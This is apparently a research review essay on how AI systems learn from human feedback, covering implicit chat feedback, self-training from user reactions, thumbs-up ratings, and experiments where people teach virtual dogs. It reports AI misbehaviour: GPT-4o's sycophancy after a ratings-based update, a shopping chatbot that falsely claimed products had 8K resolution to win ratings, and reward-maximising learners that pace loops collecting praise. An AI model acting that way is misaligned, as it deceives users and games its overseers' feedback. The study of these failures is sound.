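In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied how often people give such feedback without being asked. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations from two collections, LMSYS (from a website where people compare chatbots) and WildChat (from a free service whose users agreed to share their logs). The second message contained feedback in 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations and 30 of 34 WildChat conversations. From the fifth message on, nearly every message contained feedback (24 of 25 and 85 of 86). Praise was rare, and the count of negative feedback is broad, since it includes rephrasing a request or asking for missing details.

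Refusals explain little of the criticism, since they made up less than 3% of the chatbots' answers whether users reacted well, badly or not at all. Praise is harder to interpret because many of the requests that led to it in LMSYS were attempts to make the chatbot break its rules, and users praised it for going along. A chatbot that treats all praise as reward would learn to break its rules more often. When Liu and colleagues trained a model called Vicuna to favour praised answers and avoid criticised ones in LMSYS, its score stayed at 6.09 on the MTBench benchmark and fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on another benchmark, WildBench.

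They then tested whether the content of a complaint helps. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrote answers that had drawn negative feedback, using either the original request alone or both the request and the complaint. They trained two smaller models on 20,000 conversations with rewritten answers.

| Logs and model | MTBench, request alone | MTBench, with complaint | WildBench, request alone | WildBench, with complaint |
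|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of four cases on MTBench, which consists of 80 short questions, and hurt in all four on WildBench, whose requests are longer and more complex. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench users already spell out what they want, so a model that has learned to guess unspoken wishes may follow their instructions less closely. For example, a model trained on the complaint "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" might add things that nobody asked for. The researchers did not test this explanation, and errors in identifying complaints could also explain the result. In a check against the hand-labelled conversations, only 61% of the messages that the program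 flagged as complaints contained feedback. Some of the rewritten answers may therefore have responded to a new request as if it were a complaint about the previous answer.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) blame the evaluation instead in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve them. A small model fixed 49% of the errors with no feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix it. A bad rating is therefore useful, but a correction raises the fix rate about three times as much. With complaints from real conversations, the small model's success rate rose from 26% to 53% and a larger model's from 70% to 89%.

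Yet in the real conversations where only the version written with feedback had fixed the larger model's problem, a language model judging the two versions preferred that one just 34% of the time. The judge's errors may explain some earlier disappointing results, but probably not the contrast between MTBench and WildBench, since Liu and colleagues used the same judge for both. The evidence from real conversations is also weaker than the evidence from planted errors, because a language model decided whether each problem had been fixed, and it agreed with human annotators only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement, against 0.81 for planted errors).

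### Comparing the model with and without the reply

Kleine Buening and colleagues let the model interpret the reply itself. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), relies on the fact that a model can often improve an answer once it has seen the complaint. The program shows the model the original conversation again, with the user's reply added as a message from the future. It then calculates how likely the model would now be to write each token (a word or part of a word) of the answer it gave. If x is the conversation, o the reply and yᵢ the i-th token, the learning signal for that token is

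Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)].

Suppose the model gives the following probabilities for the start of "YES, water is wet".

| Token | Without the reply | With the reply | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.41 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.22 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.34 |

Training makes "YES" somewhat more likely and the comma much less likely, so the model will tend to stop after one word next time. The log-ratio serves the same purpose as the trainer's feedback in COACH, except that one reply produces a separate value for every token. However, if the model misinterprets the reply, it will train itself on that misinterpretation.

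Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's. It also improved from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on hard mathematics and coding questions. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B still gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval but lost 0.6 points on the hard questions.

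The method also handled replies that were not feedback. When a user asked for an email and then wrote "What is 27*4?", the log-ratios were close to zero. In a separate test with simulated users who preferred a certain style, after 50 interactions a judge favoured the trained model over the original more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user reversed its preference after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new one.

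Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why SDPO should serve the user. They assume that she is Boltzmann-rational in choosing her next message, and that the model updates on her reply exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. The average log-ratio for an answer y is then

r(x, y) − log Z(x, y),

where r is the answer's value to her and Z is a normalising term. They describe both assumptions as idealised and interpret the result as showing that SDPO implicitly maximises her reward.

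But Z also depends on the answer, so the formula supports this interpretation only if Z is about the same for all answers. Suppose an answer is worth 5 to the user whatever she writes next. Then log Z is also 5, and the answer scores zero, the same as an answer worth nothing to her. Under these assumptions, the score measures how much the answer changes what she is likely to say, so an answer that provokes an unusual complaint can score well. The evidence for SDPO is therefore its test results rather than this derivation. The method also learns nothing from a user who leaves without replying, even if she left because the answer was perfect.

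### Whose preference is it?

Training a chatbot on everyone's conversations applies one user's wishes to all users. In data from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a language model classified only 47.9% of complaints as ones that should affect the answer for other users who asked the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the next person who asks for one may still want cheese.

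Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each reply into separate points and ask whether an answer that ignored a point could still fully satisfy the original request. If it could not, the point is a required fix, and the model learns it as part of its default behaviour. For example, "I said YES or NO only" is a required fix because the request already contained that rule. If the answer could still satisfy the request, the point is an optional refinement, such as a request to explain something with a kitchen analogy. A second component learns when to apply such refinements to a finished draft. The method ignores anything unclear or unrelated. In real conversations, Qwen3-8B classified 19.4% of points as fixes, 42.9% as refinements and 37.7% as nothing to learn from.

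On MemoryBench, a benchmark with simulated feedback, this method raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while SDPO reached 49.6. With Ministral3-14B, putting both fixes and refinements into the default behaviour lowered the score from 53.2 to 51.1. Real users are harder to learn from. Fully usable feedback appeared in 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of the real ones. After training on real conversations, Ministral's win rate against the logged answers rose by only about one percentage point.

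### Why a model should ignore unclear reactions

A chatbot that learns from its users every day also learns from its misreadings of them, and these can build up. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied this in 127 simulated runs lasting from 14 days to a year. Small Qwen3 models attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. In most runs, the task was to buy a suitable product in a simulated shop. The table shows average scores out of 100 on new tasks after 14 days, in an experiment with simulated users who reacted plainly to the result.

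| Who chose the lessons | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | 27.0 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | 23.1 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14.2 |

Models that judged themselves learned quickly at first, then lost most of their gains. Five models that judged themselves using the user's words continued for a year and ended with an average score of 5.

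Kongsilp then trained a separate model to judge each attempt from the user's request and reaction alone, and kept this judge fixed while the shopping model learned. The simulated users now behaved more like real people, who are often polite about failure. One left saying "thank you so much for trying to help me!" after the shopping model had bought nothing. The judge gave this reaction the top score, with 92% confidence. In three of five runs, the shopping model trained on such goodbyes on the first night, and its score fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered.

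The next version of the judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. If it was not, the shopping model learned nothing from it. On recorded reactions, the new judge misclassified 1.0% of polite goodbyes and complaints as success, compared with 15.8% before. It also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. Four of five runs then scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 achieved with the true outcome.

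Ignoring unclear reactions is worthwhile because skipping a genuine approval loses one lesson, while accepting a failed attempt can spoil most of a night's training, since these models had at most six lessons on the first night. Of the 20 runs with a separate judge, seven included a failed attempt among the first night's lessons, and six of those seven ended at 0 to 3. Of the other 13, one never learned anything and the rest ended at 28 or higher.

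The size of this effect may be specific to the shop, where the models mostly learned to complete a purchase. They bought something in 19% of test tasks before training and in 99% after two weeks of training on the true outcome. A few bad lessons were enough to stop them buying. The improved judge did not test the idea independently, because its labelling guide contained an example almost identical to the goodbye that had misled the earlier version.

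Caution solved the problem only temporarily. By day 60, the four successful runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though few of their lessons were wrong. They had received about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for models trained on the true outcome, but Kongsilp does not know whether having fewer lessons caused the decline.

A chatbot that reads its users perfectly can still learn the wrong thing when they don't know what happened. In a customer-service test, simulated customers could not see the database that showed whether the agent had done its job. They sincerely thanked it for failures, and 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Training on the true outcome also lowered it, to 13%, so misplaced thanks probably caused only part of the drop.

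Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do, since a shopper may say a polite goodbye without buying anything. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) combines purchases with users' follow-up messages. Purchases are reliable evidence but are rare and come late, while follow-up messages can explain why a recommendation failed.

### Averaging a user's interventions

Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, treat replies as evidence of a lasting preference. They assume that when a user intervenes, the next answer satisfies her more than the last one did on average:

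E[R(answer after) − R(answer before)] > 0,

where R is her satisfaction, judged against her original request. Individual interventions may fail or simply move the conversation on. But if she often asks for missing steps, the changes she causes should have something in common.

UPSHIFT looks for this common part in the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes while writing. For each conversation, it subtracts the first answer's activations from a later answer's, then averages the differences over all of the user's conversations. If the parts specific to each conversation are independent, averaging over 60 conversations shrinks them by a factor of √60, or almost 8, and leaves the common part intact. Whenever the user asks something new, UPSHIFT adds a small multiple of this average to the activations, without changing the model's parameters.

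Wang and colleagues tested UPSHIFT with 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles. Each had 60 conversations with a model and then asked about ten new topics. A language model that knew the user's profile compared the answers, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings. The best version of UPSHIFT raised Qwen3-8B's rating from 1364 to 1605 and Qwen3-32B's from 1342 to 1592. With a gap of this size, the higher-rated model is expected to win about 80% of direct comparisons.

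However, much of the gain may come from changes that most of these simulated users liked, rather than from changes specific to each user. In a check with five users, a user's own average beat those of other users by only 32 to 105 points. The profiles also contained no preferences about answers, so one language model had to invent them and another had to guess them when judging.

The assumption that a chatbot's answer improves after a user complains may hold only weakly. Liu and colleagues used a program to score chatbots' answers before and after complaints in LMSYS conversations. The later answer scored higher 58% of the time when the program could see the complaint, but only 25% of the time when it saw just the original request. The program's scores may not match users' judgments, and the chatbots were older models, but a complaint clearly does not guarantee a better answer. Wang and colleagues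 also warn that users may steer a model towards flattery or unjustified confidence.

### What a thumbs-up measures

Ratings are easier to use than replies because they come as numbers. But a thumbs-up records only that the user liked an answer when she read it, possibly for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering one. These people were more likely than those who chose the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective assistant 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly flattering one 4.47.

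In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update added an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

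This is again the sum of two rewards, with a weight β on the human signal. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on the main reward but 0.5 higher on the predicted thumbs rating. The flattering answer then has the higher total reward once β exceeds 0.4. OpenAI has not published its weights, and it named other possible contributors, such as the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

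The usual checks didn't catch the problem, partly because they relied on the same kind of evidence. In a trial before release, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout was complete. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

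OpenAI still considers the data useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks that using thumbs-up data at all is risky. Both can be right because a thumbs-up, unlike a thumbs-down, may show only that the user was pleased.

Users may rate a chatbot's help more accurately once they can see the harm it has done. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined how users rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that had the potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when a user's values or actions had actually been distorted, but still above average when the user's beliefs had been. This may be because people can come to regret acting on bad advice but usually don't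 know when one of their beliefs is false. The ratings covered whole conversations, though, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated different answers.

### Rating advice after seeing the result

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether a chatbot learns better from ratings given later. They trained two versions of a shopping chatbot on preferences from a language model that played the customer. One version learned from judgements made right after the conversation. The other learned from judgements made after the simulated customer had decided whether to buy and found out whether the product met its needs.

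Two hundred people then each used one of the two chatbots to shop for a product with a required feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. They rated the chatbot straight after deciding whether to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it had the feature, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Liang and colleagues also scored each person's decision. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

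| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements made with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the person did | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only these would have seen no reason to prefer the second chatbot. The first chatbot had learned to create false hopes, such as by claiming that products had 8K resolution when none did. Its immediate ratings were not significantly correlated with how well people did, but the second chatbot's were. How informative a rating is therefore depends on what the chatbot has learned to do to get it.

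The later judgements help because the chatbot can influence what a customer expects but not what the product turns out to be. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if a model simulates the result, as it did in training, as long as the simulation does not depend on what the chatbot said. The simulation may still be wrong, but the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the customer about the result. Advice in the shop was easy to judge because one fact about the product settled whether it had been good. Liang and colleagues expect that advice with effects over many stages will need more elaborate simulations.

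## First dispute: what do people mean when they teach?

Liang and colleagues found that people rate a shopping chatbot more accurately once they know how their purchase turned out. But even a well-informed rating can be meant either as a reward for the agent to collect or as a judgment of what the agent did. Experimenters can compare these first two views by checking which kind of learner people's feedback would successfully teach.

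Most tasks can't show whether a teacher means feedback as an incentive or as a verdict on the learner's action. If a dog has to press a lever once, either kind of teacher will give it a biscuit for pressing. The two views predict different feedback only when a task takes several steps, the learner can return to an earlier position, and the learner cares about later rewards. A teacher who gives incentives then has to avoid creating loops that earn the learner a net reward, while one who gives verdicts can praise every correct step.

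### The dog and the garden path

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, built a task around this difference. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid and has to reach a house in the top right corner. The correct route follows a path up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are a garden the dog should avoid.

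Suppose a teacher gives the dog +1 for every correct step and −1 for every wrong one. The dog walks up, up and right, earning +1 for each step. It then takes two steps down through the garden, getting −1 for each, and earns +1 for moving left out of the garden to where it started. The loop totals +2. With a discount factor of 0.9, repeating it forever is worth about 4.09, while walking straight into the house is worth 3.44, so a dog that maximised reward would stay outside. A teacher who expected this could reward only the arrival at the house, or punish the garden steps more.

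Ho and colleagues define two learners. The reward-maximising learner treats feedback as reward and chooses the actions with the highest long-run value. The action-signalling learner tries to infer the policy π* that the teacher has in mind:

P(π* | feedback) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

Here f₁ is the feedback for action a₁ in state s₁, and so on. The learner expects praise for actions that match π* and punishment for those that don't, and it picks the action most likely to be correct in each state. The experiments test which learner could make sense of feedback from real teachers, and neither model describes the teacher.

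### Judging one step at a time

In Experiment 1a, 39 online workers each watched 24 dogs take one step each, covering every possible step on the grid. They responded on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). They also said whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of reward and punishment to nothing. For example, 25 of the 39 thought a dog would accept two scoldings to get two praises, and 35 thought it would accept them to get four.

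The researchers used these answers to check for loops that the participants themselves should have expected a dog to like. By this test, 36 of the 39 participants created at least one reward cycle. For loops through the garden, the test relied on the participant's answers about what dogs prefer. Walking back and forth on the path counted if the participant rewarded both steps, since the loop would then contain nothing unpleasant for a dog. The six-step loop described above earned an average of +1.20.

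The slider mixed typical incentives (biscuits and shocks) with typical messages (praise and scolding), which could have affected how people taught. In Experiment 1b, 40 people therefore used a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another 40 used a purely verbal one, from harsh scolding to strong praise. Reward cycles appeared in feedback from 36 people using the physical scale and 35 using the verbal one. Groups of 40 could be too small to reveal a modest difference, but the people using the physical scale clearly did not switch to careful incentives.

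### Praise for being in the right place

The case against the reward view is stronger than the case for the particular verdict model that Ho and colleagues compared with it. When they sorted the 39 participants in Experiment 1a by feedback pattern, 15 fell into a group that rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 16 fell into a group that rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even if it was walking away from the house, and punished it for stepping onto the garden. The remaining eight fitted neither group.

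Neither model predicts the larger group's behaviour, which the researchers call state training. When asked beforehand what the dog should learn, 11 of the group's 16 members mentioned the house, so most of them had understood the task. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first and the direction later, or they may have assumed that the dog could already tell path from garden. The exact split between groups depends on how participants are sorted. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier analysis of the same data, used a different measure of similarity and put 17 people in each of the two main groups. It found only one participant whose feedback followed the reward-maximising pattern.

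State training is a problem for both views. A reward maximiser could collect praise by pacing up and down the path. An agent such as Advise, which takes praise to mean that a move was right, would learn to stay on the path but not which way to walk. The experiment may have encouraged state training, because participants saw each dog take only one step and could not teach in stages.

People may also reward an action before the learner takes it. Thomaz and Breazeal, whose 18 trainers gave mostly positive signals, found that people rewarded actions they expected or wanted the agent to take next. Najar and Chetouani would call such a signal guidance rather than feedback. Both learners that Ho and colleagues define would credit the signal to the step the agent had just taken.

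### Teaching one learner over time

A teacher might praise every step at first and stop once the dog knows the route. Experiment 2a tested this with 37 people who each trained one dog over eight "days", each a single run of at most six steps. Participants believed they were teaching the dog, but the researchers had programmed it to improve whatever the participants did. The dog walked the route perfectly on days 6 and 7, then took the six-step loop on day 8. People rewarded correct steps less as the dog improved, but the loop still earned an average of +0.67, and 24 of the 37 gave it a positive total.

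In Experiment 2b, with 41 participants, the dog walked perfectly for seven days in a row before it took the loop. Feedback for the loop then averaged +0.19, not significantly different from zero (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.55), though people still rewarded the correct steps. Ho and colleagues argue that someone who wanted to remove the loop could have done so much sooner, and that other loops may have remained. But on average, teachers no longer clearly rewarded the one loop tested, so this result is weaker evidence against the reward view than the earlier ones. The fading praise also doesn't fit a teacher who simply labels each step right or wrong, and fits better with the policy-dependent feedback that MacGlashan and colleagues describe.

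These participants judged the dog's progress well. In Experiment 2a, their ratings of its ability correlated with its actual ability at 0.95 on average. The people in Solomon and colleagues' study were much worse at judging whether an update had improved an agent, probably because they had to predict its behaviour on boards they hadn't seen, whereas these participants rated a dog they had just watched on one small map.

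### When the learner exploits the praise

In Experiment 3, people taught programs that actually learned from them. The experiment had three versions with 180 participants each, and every participant taught one of six learners for ten runs of at most ten steps each. Four learners maximised reward. They differed in whether they learned by trial and error or planned ahead, and in whether they started optimistic about places they had not visited. The other two were action-signalling learners with different initial beliefs about what the teacher might want. The learners were presented as dogs in the first two versions. They took a random step 20% of the time in the first version and always followed what they had learned in the second. In the third, the learner was presented as a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet.

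In simulations, ten runs were enough for a program to teach all six learners if it gave a large reward for reaching the goal by the path and punished steps into the garden or back along the path. A program that rewarded every correct step succeeded mainly with the action-signalling learners.

The human teachers got similar results to the second program. They taught all six learners to stay on the path, but only the action-signalling learners reliably went on to the goal. Many of the others walked around collecting praise instead. In all three versions, people had less success overall with learners that planned ahead than with those that learned by trial and error. The planners were better at finding the loops, as in Knox and Stone's pit experiment, where the more capable planner behaved worse.

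Ho and colleagues found no sign that teachers adapted to a learner that exploited their feedback. In the first version, people rewarded the correct steps before the goal just as much when the learner maximised reward as when it interpreted praise as a signal. They also gave the planners more reward than the trial-and-error learners. In the second, they gave the reward maximisers larger rewards for the later steps. In the third, the rewards did not differ detectably between learners.

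Knox and Stone's trainers did adapt, and most of those who taught far-sighted agents switched to giving mostly punishment. The two findings may be compatible, because Ho and colleagues tested for adaptation only in the rewards for correct steps. Some of their teachers may have punished wrong steps more, but not enough to get these learners to the goal. In both studies, a designer could not rely on people to repair a reward-maximising agent by changing how they taught.

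The success of the action-signalling learners also suggests that state training has limited importance. If half of the teachers had kept praising steps in both directions, these learners should have struggled to find the goal. People may therefore give more directional feedback when they can follow one learner over several runs.

All of these experiments used the same small map, designed so that reasonable verdicts would create a loop. The participants taught cartoon dogs and a cartoon child, never anything presented as a robot or an AI system. The results rule out the idea that most untrained people design incentives for a reward maximiser, at least in this setting, but they don't show that people use a single alternative.

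### Punishment as a message

Other research on reward and punishment between people supports the same conclusion. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, report four experiments on what people expect punishment to do. People expected a harmless punishment that carried a message to work as well as a harmful one, and in some situations they preferred the harmless one. If punishment were only an incentive, a harmless one should not work. People also looked for the message in a punishment and expected it to teach more when the intention behind it was easy to infer. The experiments concern people's expectations, though, and a harmless punishment might still work less well in practice.

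In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue on theoretical grounds that learners should treat feedback from other people as information about the value of an action. They imagine a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. The student keeps writing them after the mentor has stopped reading his work, whereas a learner that only wanted praise would give up the habit. The example is not decisive, because clear writing may bring the student other rewards. Still, a designer would want a taught robot to be like this student and keep behaving well when nobody is watching.

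Feedback can also be a message and an incentive at once. Ho and colleagues (2019) point out that a treat probably can't mean "wrong" as easily as it means "right", and that it can signal approval partly because it is pleasant. They therefore expect people to mix the two strategies in many situations.

### What people compare when they choose between clips

A similar dispute arises when people compare two clips of an agent's behaviour. Most algorithms assume that people prefer the clip in which the agent earned more. The sum of the rewards within a clip is its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead prefer the clip that shows better decisions. They measure this with regret, which is the amount of return the agent gave up by not acting optimally. If actions have no random effects and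 there is no discounting,

regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)],

where V*(s) is the best return the agent could get from state s onwards. A clip in which every step is optimal has a regret of zero. Regret is also the sum of the advantages of the steps with the sign reversed, measured against the optimal policy. It is therefore a form of the verdict view, with a fixed standard instead of COACH's standard, which moves with the agent's current policy.

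Suppose each move in the row of cells gives the robot a reward of −1, and the robot picks up a coin with a reward of 1 when it first enters cell 1. In clip A, the robot starts in cell 3 and moves left twice, away from the goal, and collects the coin. In clip B, it starts in cell 1 and moves right twice.

| | Clip A (left, left) | Clip B (right, right) |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 + 0 = −1 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
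| Best return from the start of the clip | −1 | −3 |
| Best return from the end of the clip | −3 | −1 |
| Regret | −1 − (−1 − 3) = 3 | −3 − (−2 − 1) = 0 |

With the Bradley–Terry formula, the partial-return model predicts that a person will choose clip A 73% of the time, because A's partial return is 1 higher. The regret model predicts that she will choose clip B 95% of the time. Without the coin, both clips would have a partial return of −2, and clip A would have a regret of 4. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) includes a pair of clips with these same values. For that pair, the partial-return model predicts an even split, although most people would probably prefer the robot heading for the goal.

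An algorithm that assumes the wrong model misinterprets the person's choice. If she picks clip B because the robot is going the right way, an algorithm based on partial return infers that the two moves to the right themselves earned more than the two moves to the left and the coin.

Knox and colleagues collected preferences from online workers in a delivery game. A vehicle crosses a grid, incurs a penalty for each move, can pick up coins, and ends its trip by reaching its destination (+50) or hitting a sheep (−50). The researchers report that regret predicted people's choices better than partial return. Reward functions learned with the regret model also produced behaviour that better matched what people wanted.

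Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, give further figures from similar games. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on comparisons like these.) In four control groups, which received no help towards either model, people chose the clip with less regret 56% to 73% of the time and the clip with the higher partial return 49% to 60% of the time. In every group, regret predicted choices better than partial return did but got more than a quarter of them wrong, so people were also using something else or making mistakes.

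It is less certain that people were judging decisions. In a game without chance, regret depends on what the agent earned and on how good a position it ended up in, so someone who preferred clips with good prospects would make the same choices as someone who assessed each decision. When chance is involved, the two judgments can differ. Buying a lottery ticket, for example, is usually a bad decision even if the ticket wins. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random exit. In that version, the control group chose the clip with the better decisions 65.9% of the time and the clip with the better change in prospects, including what the vehicle had earned, 67.8% of the time. The difference is too small to show which measure matters to people. The evidence better supports the simpler conclusion that they look beyond what happens within the clip.

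### Changing the teacher instead of the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried the opposite approach. They kept the algorithm's assumption and tested three interventions to get people to follow it.

The first showed each clip's partial return or regret next to it. This would be impossible in practice, because the program would need the reward function it is supposed to learn. The second trained people to calculate one of the two quantities, with worked examples and practice pairs. The third changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

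The table shows how often people chose the clip that the intended model favours.

| Intervention | Intended model | Control group | After intervention | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the numbers | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Train people in the same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
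| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | No |
| Change the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | No |

Showing the numbers raised agreement by 20 to 27 percentage points. Training had a large effect for partial return but little or none for regret, partly because people were already closer to the regret model. Changing the question moved people about 10 points towards partial return and had no clear effect for regret. In the game with tunnels, changing the question did not significantly increase agreement with the model it was meant to encourage.

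The first intervention had about 40 people in each group, but the others had nine or ten. The statistical tests for these smaller groups treat several hundred choices as independent, so a few unusual participants could have had a large influence. The researchers also excluded people who misunderstood the game or preferred a clip that ended with the vehicle hitting a sheep. This removed 19 of 49 people from the experiment with training in the same game and 33 of 60 from the first experiment on wording.

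When people's choices agreed more with the model, the algorithm usually learned better reward functions, with one exception. People trained to follow partial return did so, but the algorithm learned worse reward functions from their choices than from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this at least partly to a lack of clips in which one run ended early, which the partial-return model needs. Training people to fit a model doesn't help if the algorithm can't use that model to learn the task from the available clips.

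### Who carries the burden?

Training removes some ambiguity. If everyone who compares two clips has learned to add up the rewards within them, a designer has good reason to interpret their choices as partial return. But training also gives teachers work that the algorithm would otherwise do, and judging clips by regret is harder than judging them by partial return. After training for regret and then learning a second game, people rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 out of 7, compared with 1.2 for those trained in partial return. They also felt less able to calculate the quantity they had learned.

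Training can also make people express something other than their own judgement. In the same game, people trained in partial return were asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better. Their answers averaged 4.2 out of 7, while people trained in regret gave their own rule 6.3. Many in the first group were therefore following a rule they only half accepted. This may be acceptable if the designer knows exactly what the rule leaves out, but the algorithm can't recover information that people have learned to withhold. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of comparison. Partial return would show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and regret would show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

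The researchers intend to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. They could check this in their games because they had taught everyone the same reward function. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the person's reward function, so a designer could not easily tell whether training had helped the person express her preferences more clearly or had changed them. An instruction can also make feedback less useful, as it did when Cederborg and colleagues told people that Pac-Man would take silence as approval.

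Training people to follow a rule when they give feedback is most realistic when they are paid to compare outputs, because a company can test them and exclude those who don't follow it. Training helps little with someone who presses a thumbs-up in passing, and not at all with someone who frowns without knowing that a robot is watching. For these signals, the agent has to adapt its interpretation to the person.

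### An experiment for today's agents

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most chatbot training treats a whole answer as a single step, which makes the competing models of preference almost indistinguishable. The differences matter when a language-model agent works for an hour on booking a trip or repairing a program, and its user approves or criticises steps along the way. Studies of dogs on nine tiles can't show how people would treat such an agent. People may also teach differently when they know they are training an AI system. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier work in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement to instil norms they wanted the system to learn.

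An experiment to settle this dispute would give people a task with many steps and randomly assign each person an agent that learns from their feedback as it works. One agent would maximise the feedback as reward, a second would treat it as a judgment of each step against the best available one, and a third would treat it as a comparison with the agent's own usual behaviour. The task would need a useful step that the agent could repeat for praise without making progress, such as rerunning the same tests. To detect state training, it would also need steps that are allowed but don't advance the task.

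Each person would first write down what counts as success, so that independent judges could score the result without relying on the feedback. If people use feedback as an incentive, they should stop praising the repeated step once the first agent exploits it, and that agent should then finish the task. If they judge each step against a fixed standard, they should keep praising correct steps after the agent has mastered them, while people who compare the agent with its usual behaviour should gradually stop. The sessions would have to continue well past that point, because praise fades slowly. The loop still produced a net positive reward after two perfect runs in Experiment 2a, but no longer clearly did after seven in Experiment 2b.

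The same people could then compare unfinished runs in which the agent that had achieved more so far had made worse decisions. Some of these runs should turn out well or badly by luck, to separate a preference for good decisions from a preference for good prospects. Half of the participants would learn beforehand how their agent interprets feedback. If this information made all three agents equally successful, designers could choose the interpretation that was easiest to compute and explain it to users. If the reward-maximising agent still failed, designers would have to change the agent, not just explain it.

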